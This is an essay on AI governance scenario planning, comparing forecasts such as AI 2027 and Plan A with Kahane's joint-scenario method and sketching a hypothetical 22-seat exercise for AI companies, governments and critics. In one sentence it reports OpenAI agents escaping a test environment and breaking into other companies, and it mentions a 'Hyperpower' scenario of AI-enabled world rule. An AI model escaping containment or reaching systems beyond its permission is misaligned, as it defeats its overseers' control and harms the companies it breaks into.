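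In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of five scenarios, each with two endings. It arranges them by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. CFG says its team cut a list of 25 factors to nine and turned those into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The team discarded any of the 512 possible sets of answers that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised its drafts after comments from outside experts.

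One of the discarded futures had powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. CFG left it out because misuse matters more to policymakers and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought this future unlikely. These are reasonable grounds, but a reader of only the finished stories could conclude that powerful open models always end in serious harm. The Mont Fleur stories had a similar gap around radical redistribution.

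In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued for scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. It also founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group in which CFG's researchers and others criticised one another's work.

The table compares the four documents with an exercise of Kahane's kind.

| | Who writes it | Will, should or could | Probabilities or dates | Intended users | What counts as success |
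|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Forecasters and a blogger | Will (a best guess) | Dates, with stated uncertainty | Anyone debating where AI is heading | Events bear it out, or show where it went wrong |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Six authors, mostly from the same group | Should, with forecasts of how others respond | Dates that depend on good American decisions | Policymakers and voters | Governments adopt it, or someone writes a better plan |
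| GO-Science | Officials, with outside experts | Could | Illustrative dates, no probabilities | UK policy teams | Policies that work in several futures |
| CFG | Think-tank researchers, with outside experts | Could | Plausible paths, not predictions | Policymakers | Decisions that take account of several futures |
| Kahane's method | Opponents who share the situation | Could, then should | A time horizon, no probabilities | The team, then its members' organisations | Members understand and trust one another better, and act differently |

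### Role-playing an AI race

Tabletop exercises are closer to Kahane's method because participants, who play governments, companies or other actors, have to deal with one another. The AI Futures Project runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the group's scenario, when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. RAND, an American research institute, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times. Participants played senior officials who had to advise the president about a massive cyberattack of unknown origin.

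Intelligence Rising is a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began to develop in the late 2010s. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described more than 30 early events and judged the approach promising. Players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances. It can keep these choices secret, and a facilitator then determines what happens. If a team reaches the most advanced level of AI, a dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe.

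In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. States often tried to negotiate near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but when the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one defected. The best prospects came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and agreeing on strong verification.

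The evidence for these findings is limited. They rest on the reflections of three facilitators who designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the study. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. They also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which partly explains why governments in the game were slow. At least 39 of the games included participants with expert knowledge, and the study does show how people with some knowledge of AI tend to behave under those rules. It is much weaker evidence of how often real governments would break an agreement.

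Early versions of the game had other teams, but the designers found that actors who could neither build nor regulate advanced AI had few moves and little effect on the outcome. That is a sensible reason to leave them out of a game about a race, but Kahane would want some of them on a scenario team, because they may have to live with a settlement and may be able to block it.

A role-player can discover how the AI race looks from Beijing, but a concession made in role does not commit anyone in China. The players also do not have to end the game with an agreed account of what could happen. At Mont Fleur, the mining executive and the union leader took part as themselves, and both had to be able to accept the final stories.

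### The argument over Plan A

Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer and once worked for the UK government, published nine objections to Plan A. The AI Futures Project quoted them at length and answered them in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier disliked the format because a scenario fixes its assumptions in advance, blends description, prediction and recommendation, and uses detail that makes the whole seem more coherent than it is. He also thought that Plan A would give states the tools of repression, did not explain convincingly why China would agree, and moved too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that replace almost all labour.

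The authors conceded that they should have separated description from recommendation more clearly, and that they did not love their own proposal for limiting AI persuasion. They rejected most of the other criticism. They argued that the American government already has great power over AI companies, that making research public would spread that power more widely, and that China would want a deal because it is losing the race. They also accused Krier of seriously misrepresenting the plan and called much of his piece sneering.

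In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one reader counted 16 quotations under the heading "False Representations" and thought some were ordinary policy disagreements. A member of the group replied that the central disagreement was whether superintelligence is real. The reader answered that they believed in superintelligence but were still sceptical of the proposals. After two long essays, it was still unclear how much of the dispute was about what AI will be able to do rather than what governments should do about it.

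In Kahane's method, someone like Krier would raise these objections while the team was still choosing its stories. He and the authors could then have worked together on whether China could accept the deal and what would have to happen first. Instead, he asked this after they had spent most of a year on the plan, when they had a finished text to defend and he had no stake in improving it.

But publishing first did bring useful criticism. Tom Davidson warned that Plan A would let a large stock of computing power build up, which developers could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group proposed a variant that would deal with this problem and invited others to write competing scenarios. The group also admitted that it knew much more about AI than about the politics of AI. Some readers thought the plan too weak. One commenter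 on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted legal penalties for spreading new AI research, which the plan would require companies to publish. A team that included both this commenter and Krier might have found a story that neither had thought of, or settled on something too vague for either to reject.

### What forecasts and joint scenarios can each do

A forecast's clearest advantage is that people can score it and find its mistakes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario had forecast a score of 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the forecast. The scenario had put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals,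 but the group now thought the real lead was two months at most. The group had also published a graph of coding progress with an error in it, and found that actual progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the faulty curve and 104 per cent on a corrected one.

Scores still involve judgement. The 65 per cent is an average over categories, while a simple average of the individual predictions gives 75 per cent. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside count, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track and four as behind, but classed 22 as just emerging or not yet testable. Krier complained that people in the AI safety community were selective in judging their record on politics, where a forecast is harder to score. Even so, the forecasters revised their expected dates in public, moving them later during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated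 coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Nobody can score a jointly written set in this way, because the team does not say which story it expects and a set as broad as Colombia's will fit most outcomes. A mixed team may also drop whatever its members find awkward. An AI company's employee might resist a story in which the company's own product causes a disaster, and a campaigner might resist one in which light regulation works well. The test of plausibility can exclude a correct but unusual view as easily as a fanciful one. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that, according to *AI 2027*, foresaw $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. A team of opponents that year could well have rejected both predictions as implausible.

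A forecast records such a view but may not persuade people who reject its premises. Krier objected to the picture of AI behind Plan A, so more detail based on that picture was unlikely to persuade him. The AI Futures Project has tried to reach doubters with bets. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes one in which Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. A bet can settle who was right about a date, but by then it may be too late for a joint decision, and the two sides may have learned nothing about each other's reasons.

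A convener can use both kinds of scenario. In Kahane's second step, when a mixed team observes its situation, the team could invite a member of the *AI 2027* team and a forecaster who expects much slower change to serve as resource persons. It could ask both what they expect in the next two years and what would change their minds. Claims that both accept could go on its list of certainties, and disputed claims on its list of uncertainties. CFG did a little of this when it sought informal feedback on its own scenarios from the *AI 2027* team.

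Once the stories are written, the team could give each one a few signs to look for by set dates, such as the length of programming task that AI can complete alone, and check them every six months. This would make it possible to score part of the work. It is better to assign probabilities after the stories are finished, because members arguing about whether a future is likely may discard one they ought to prepare for. A tabletop exercise would suit the fourth step, in which members suppose that each scenario has come true. If a story depends on an international agreement, company staff and officials could swap roles and try to break the agreement. If they succeeded easily, the team could rewrite the story.

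## Bringing AI companies, governments and critics into one exercise

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proposed or tried Kahane's method for AI governance, and no published plan or project on AI seems to name Kahane, Reos Partners or Mont Fleur. There are more general calls for dialogue. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, for example, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to develop concrete strategies from polarised arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. In Kahane's method, opponents go further and write stories together, and a few events have come closer to that.

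### The nearest attempts

In March 2025 about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing five scenarios for AI in 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* bases the scenarios on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. In *Hyperpower*, for example, a single actor controls a superintelligence and could use it to rule the world. The participants came from government, academia and business, and included intelligence officials. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. However, the organisers had drafted the scenarios beforehand, and no trade unions or campaigners took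 part.

A European exercise was closer in form. For *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) had 21 experts work together on scenarios of how AI could change innovation and work in Europe by 2045. The participants were there for their expertise, however, and were not parties to a dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise whose organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity, but this group worked on forecasts and did not write stories.

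The best evidence that opponents in this field can write something together is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in 2025. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Members of both camps attended a two-day workshop in July to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted a text, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. They agreed on 11 points, including that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

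The statement lists predictions and policies but contains no stories, and no government official helped write it. The two opposed camps behind it also agreed on a doubtful prediction, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described a project in which AI agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and decided how to score the results. If a scenario team treats such a prediction as certain, it will build it into every story.

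In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people to the US Capitol, including two Democratic members of Congress. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, had campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI training. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records panel discussions and lists policy options that the federation drew up afterwards. Participants did not have to endorse the options. An older, undated proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, by the research group Rethink Priorities, was for leaders of several organisations already working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI to play through AI crises, partly to build trust. The proposal sets aside a version aimed at AI companies, partly because the companies are hard to influence.

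### Whether AI's rivals need one another

Kahane's first condition is that the people involved find their situation unacceptable, unstable or unsustainable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. A week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. This is much more discontent than there was in the Canadian unity exercise. But in its endorsement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI says only that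 "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, so the company may still find its present situation acceptable.

The second condition, that nobody can change the situation alone or with only their friends, holds for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competition prevents any one company from slowing down, and Anthropic argues that a lone pause would mainly change who leads. The condition does not hold for a company that wants to win, because it needs nobody's consent to carry on. The companies may also get the rules they want without their critics. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has proposed an international standards body, and a CNN report carried by KQ2 says that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive support the idea. If Washington adopted something like it, the companies would have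 changed their situation with only their friends, and would have little reason to spend ten days in an exercise with people who want to stop them.

The most serious objection to copying Mont Fleur is that South Africans had to go on living in one country, while an AI company or a government may hope to win outright. The best reply is that some South Africans, such as the leaders of the Pan Africanist Congress, also hoped to win, but then could not tell a convincing story of a revolution. A convener could ask each AI company and government for a story in which it wins the race and keeps control of what it has built, and its rivals accept the result. Some would fail, but others might succeed, since Anthropic itself says that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. *Hyperpower* is also such a story, at least up to the point where rivals respond. Telling a plausible story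 of victory could make a company or government keener to race, and a convener cannot rule that out.

The third condition, polarisation, clearly applies between the companies and their strongest critics. It applies less among the companies themselves, since several of their leaders now use similar language about pacing.

### Who could convene it

Anthropic has come closest to volunteering as convener. In June 2026 it promised to organise conversations among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. But Kahane wants conveners whom others see as advocates of the process, and Anthropic competes with the companies it would invite and has already argued for a coordinated slowdown. It made its call days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself.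 Critics aren’t convinced*.

The five state legislators who sponsored the strongest American laws on frontier AI have a similar difficulty. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They advocate an outcome, and they asked for a negotiation among companies, without critics. A government institute might look more neutral, but Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to give its latest model to a British one for testing. Attending a workshop is a smaller commitment than handing over a model, but an official invitation does not guarantee that a company will accept.

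Individual conveners do not have to be neutral. Kahane describes the university behind Mont Fleur as aligned with the ANC, yet a mining executive still joined the exercise. For AI, a reasonable choice would be a committee of five or six that includes a respected member from each main side. A university could host it, and a foundation that holds no shares in AI companies could pay for it.

Some critics would still refuse, because sitting down with the companies makes them look like responsible partners. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a related fear that the safety rules the companies propose may entrench the biggest developers, who can afford the lawyers and technical staff to comply. The best reply is that the companies are already discussing these matters with the White House, so critics who stay away lose a chance to be heard without hurting the companies. A powerful side that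 is left out may also ignore the results, as the government did in Colombia after the organisers excluded it. The conveners could also forbid members to cite their attendance in advertising, lobbying or court, though a company would still get some credit once its presence became known. Taking part would also use a far larger share of a small campaign group's staff time than of OpenAI's.

### Who could attend

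Mont Fleur depended on people speaking for themselves, which employees of AI companies may be reluctant to do in front of the companies' critics. Almost a quarter of the July letter's signatories, 267 in all, signed anonymously, according to a GitHub user's copy of the public list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter. An exercise would need each employer to promise in writing that its people may attend, need not report back and will not be punished for their opinions. Trade secrets and security details would be excluded. Former employees could speak more freely, but they have less influence inside the company.

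Meetings between rivals also raise an antitrust problem. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American antitrust law ordinarily condemns agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reason. A joint pause could count as such an agreement. The Supreme Court has rejected a claim by engineers that price competition would endanger public safety. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself and high if they sign a formal agreement. Felstead notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties, also help prove that an agreement exists.

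The first three of Kahane's steps should be fairly safe, because telling stories about what could happen commits nobody. The antitrust risk comes in the fourth and fifth, when members say what they intend to do. If two companies slowed down a month after a private workshop, a plaintiff could claim that they had agreed to it there. Even a company with a good defence could face years of litigation, triple damages and class actions, which Felstead thinks is enough to put companies off. An antitrust lawyer should therefore approve the agenda and attend the workshop. Employees should not discuss their own companies' prices, training plans or release dates, and each company should make its decisions separately afterwards. The drawback is that employees could say what an imaginary developer would do under pressure, but not what their own employer would do, which everyone else most wants to know.

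A critic who is suing one of the companies would be difficult to include because a promise of confidentiality between participants does not bind a judge, and lawyers on both sides may keep their clients from saying anything useful. A convener should not ask the critic to drop the case, just as Kahane did not ask Colombia's guerrillas for a ceasefire. It would be easier to invite someone from a plaintiff organisation who does not work on the case, or a critic with similar views who has not sued.

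Chinese participants are the hardest to recruit. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, so a team without Chinese members would be guessing about one of the main obstacles to a slowdown. Serving officials in Beijing and Washington can rarely speak for themselves. Retired officials and academics who advise the government are more realistic candidates, and the team could meet in a third country. If none can come, a second team in China could write its own scenarios and exchange drafts with the first. However, its members would not have to persuade Americans in person, and much of the method's value comes from such face-to-face persuasion.

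### An illustrative exercise

The following design is only an illustration. It has 22 seats, as Mont Fleur did.

| Seats | Who fills them | What the team would miss without them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Employees of American frontier developers, at least one of whom opposes slowing down | What the companies could live with |
| 1 | A start-up or a developer of open-weight models | How rules affect firms without large legal departments |
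| 3 | A Chinese company researcher, an academic adviser and a retired official | Whether China would accept or keep a deal |
| 4 | An official of the US executive branch, a congressional aide from each party and a state legislator | What American politics allows |
| 2 | Officials from a European country and from a country that buys its AI abroad | The interests of states that do not lead the race |
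| 3 | Someone who wants a halt, someone from a consumer group and someone who thinks the danger overstated | The main criticisms, which conflict |
| 1 | An independent evaluator of AI systems | What outsiders can verify |
| 3 | A trade unionist, an investor in data centres and a resident of a town that has one | Who pays for each future |

A facilitator would first interview all 22 participants. At the first three-day workshop, the participants would discuss a summary of the interviews and question outside specialists. At the second, they would propose as many stories as they liked and then cut the list to four. At the third, they would test the stories, perhaps in a role-play, and consider what each story would require of them.

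Suppose the team arrived at three questions like Mont Fleur's. Do the leading developers and their governments reach a binding arrangement on the pace of AI development? If so, does the arrangement leave governments able to act? If it does, do the parties keep to it when it puts them at a disadvantage? The possible answers give four stories.

In *Neck and Neck*, talks stall over antitrust law and verification, and no arrangement follows. One company pauses after an accident, falls behind, and resumes. Governments step in only after a much worse accident, with emergency powers they have little idea how to use.

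In *Standing Committee*, the parties sign a treaty, but each can veto changes to it. The largest developers help write the tests, which almost no other developer can pass. When a new danger appears that the treaty does not mention, governments discover they have promised not to act alone.

In *Fair Weather*, governments can act, and the limits hold for two years. Then share prices fall and one government suspects another of hiding a training run. It suspends its obligations for 90 days, the others follow, and developers use all the computing power they have meanwhile built up to race faster.

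The arrangement in *Convoy* specifies what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who decides. In the third year, inspectors stop a company's release worth billions, and the company's own government backs the inspectors. Some firms fail, and some useful medicines arrive late. The scenario should include conflict because Bond complained that the happy story at Mont Fleur had none.

The three questions are already biased towards an arrangement, since every path without one ends badly. The employee who opposes slowing down would be right to object, and could offer a version of *Neck and Neck* in which competition produces safer products without a disaster. The team should keep that version if nobody can show why it could not happen. For the same reason, conveners should not bring these four stories to a real team.

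The critics with the most radical demands would object to the choice of participants. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence, makes this case in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*. The article argues that a plan that fails if OpenAI's Sam Altman refuses it "is no plan at all". Altman could not stop the race by closing OpenAI, because investors might replace him and other companies would continue. The article recommends that governments take advice from experts on chips, data centres and monitoring, and give the companies no vote.

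Joining a scenario team doesn't give companies a vote on policy. Legislators can pass a law while the team meets, and *Convoy* depends on a government's power to overrule a company. Learning how companies would resist could help someone who intends to overrule them. This argument is weaker on two points. Because members must agree on which stories are plausible, any of them can quietly keep one out, which gives five company employees something close to a veto over the text. The conveners could reduce this problem by letting any three members publish a rejected story beside the others. Politicians may also use the exercise as a reason to wait, which would benefit whoever is ahead.

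People who are not on the team could be harmed by what it recommends. In the table, organised labour has one seat, and all the countries that buy their AI abroad share another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left such actors out of their AI race game because those actors had few moves. That reason does not apply to a scenario team, which can interview many more people than it seats and publish drafts for comment before the last workshop. But the conveners choose whom to hear, and people who only comment on a draft cannot block it as a member can.

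### Ten months is a long time

If a scenario team spends its first workshop on what the best AI models can do, what it learns could be out of date by its third. Mont Fleur took ten to eleven months from its first workshop to publication. According to Felstead, METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of software task AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would grow roughly sixfold during an exercise as long as Mont Fleur. Anthropic also tested its models on 129 moments when its researchers' work went off course. Its best model chose a better next step than the researchers had 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Another copy of the AI judged the choices.

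The gaps between workshops are the easiest thing to shorten. With meetings four weeks apart and publication six weeks after the last, the exercise would take about three and a half months, less than one doubling time. But members at Mont Fleur used the gaps to do research and consult others. With only four weeks, a trade unionist or a congressional aide would have little time to find out whether colleagues believed the stories, and might return at the end with conclusions those colleagues had never heard. The nine days together should stay, because Kahane thinks trust between opponents lasts longest.

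It would also help to write the stories around decisions by governments and companies, which change more slowly than models, and to keep the technical facts in an appendix that someone updates every month. The preparation may be harder to speed up. Getting permission from employers, approval from an antitrust lawyer and visas for Chinese members could easily take longer than the workshops.
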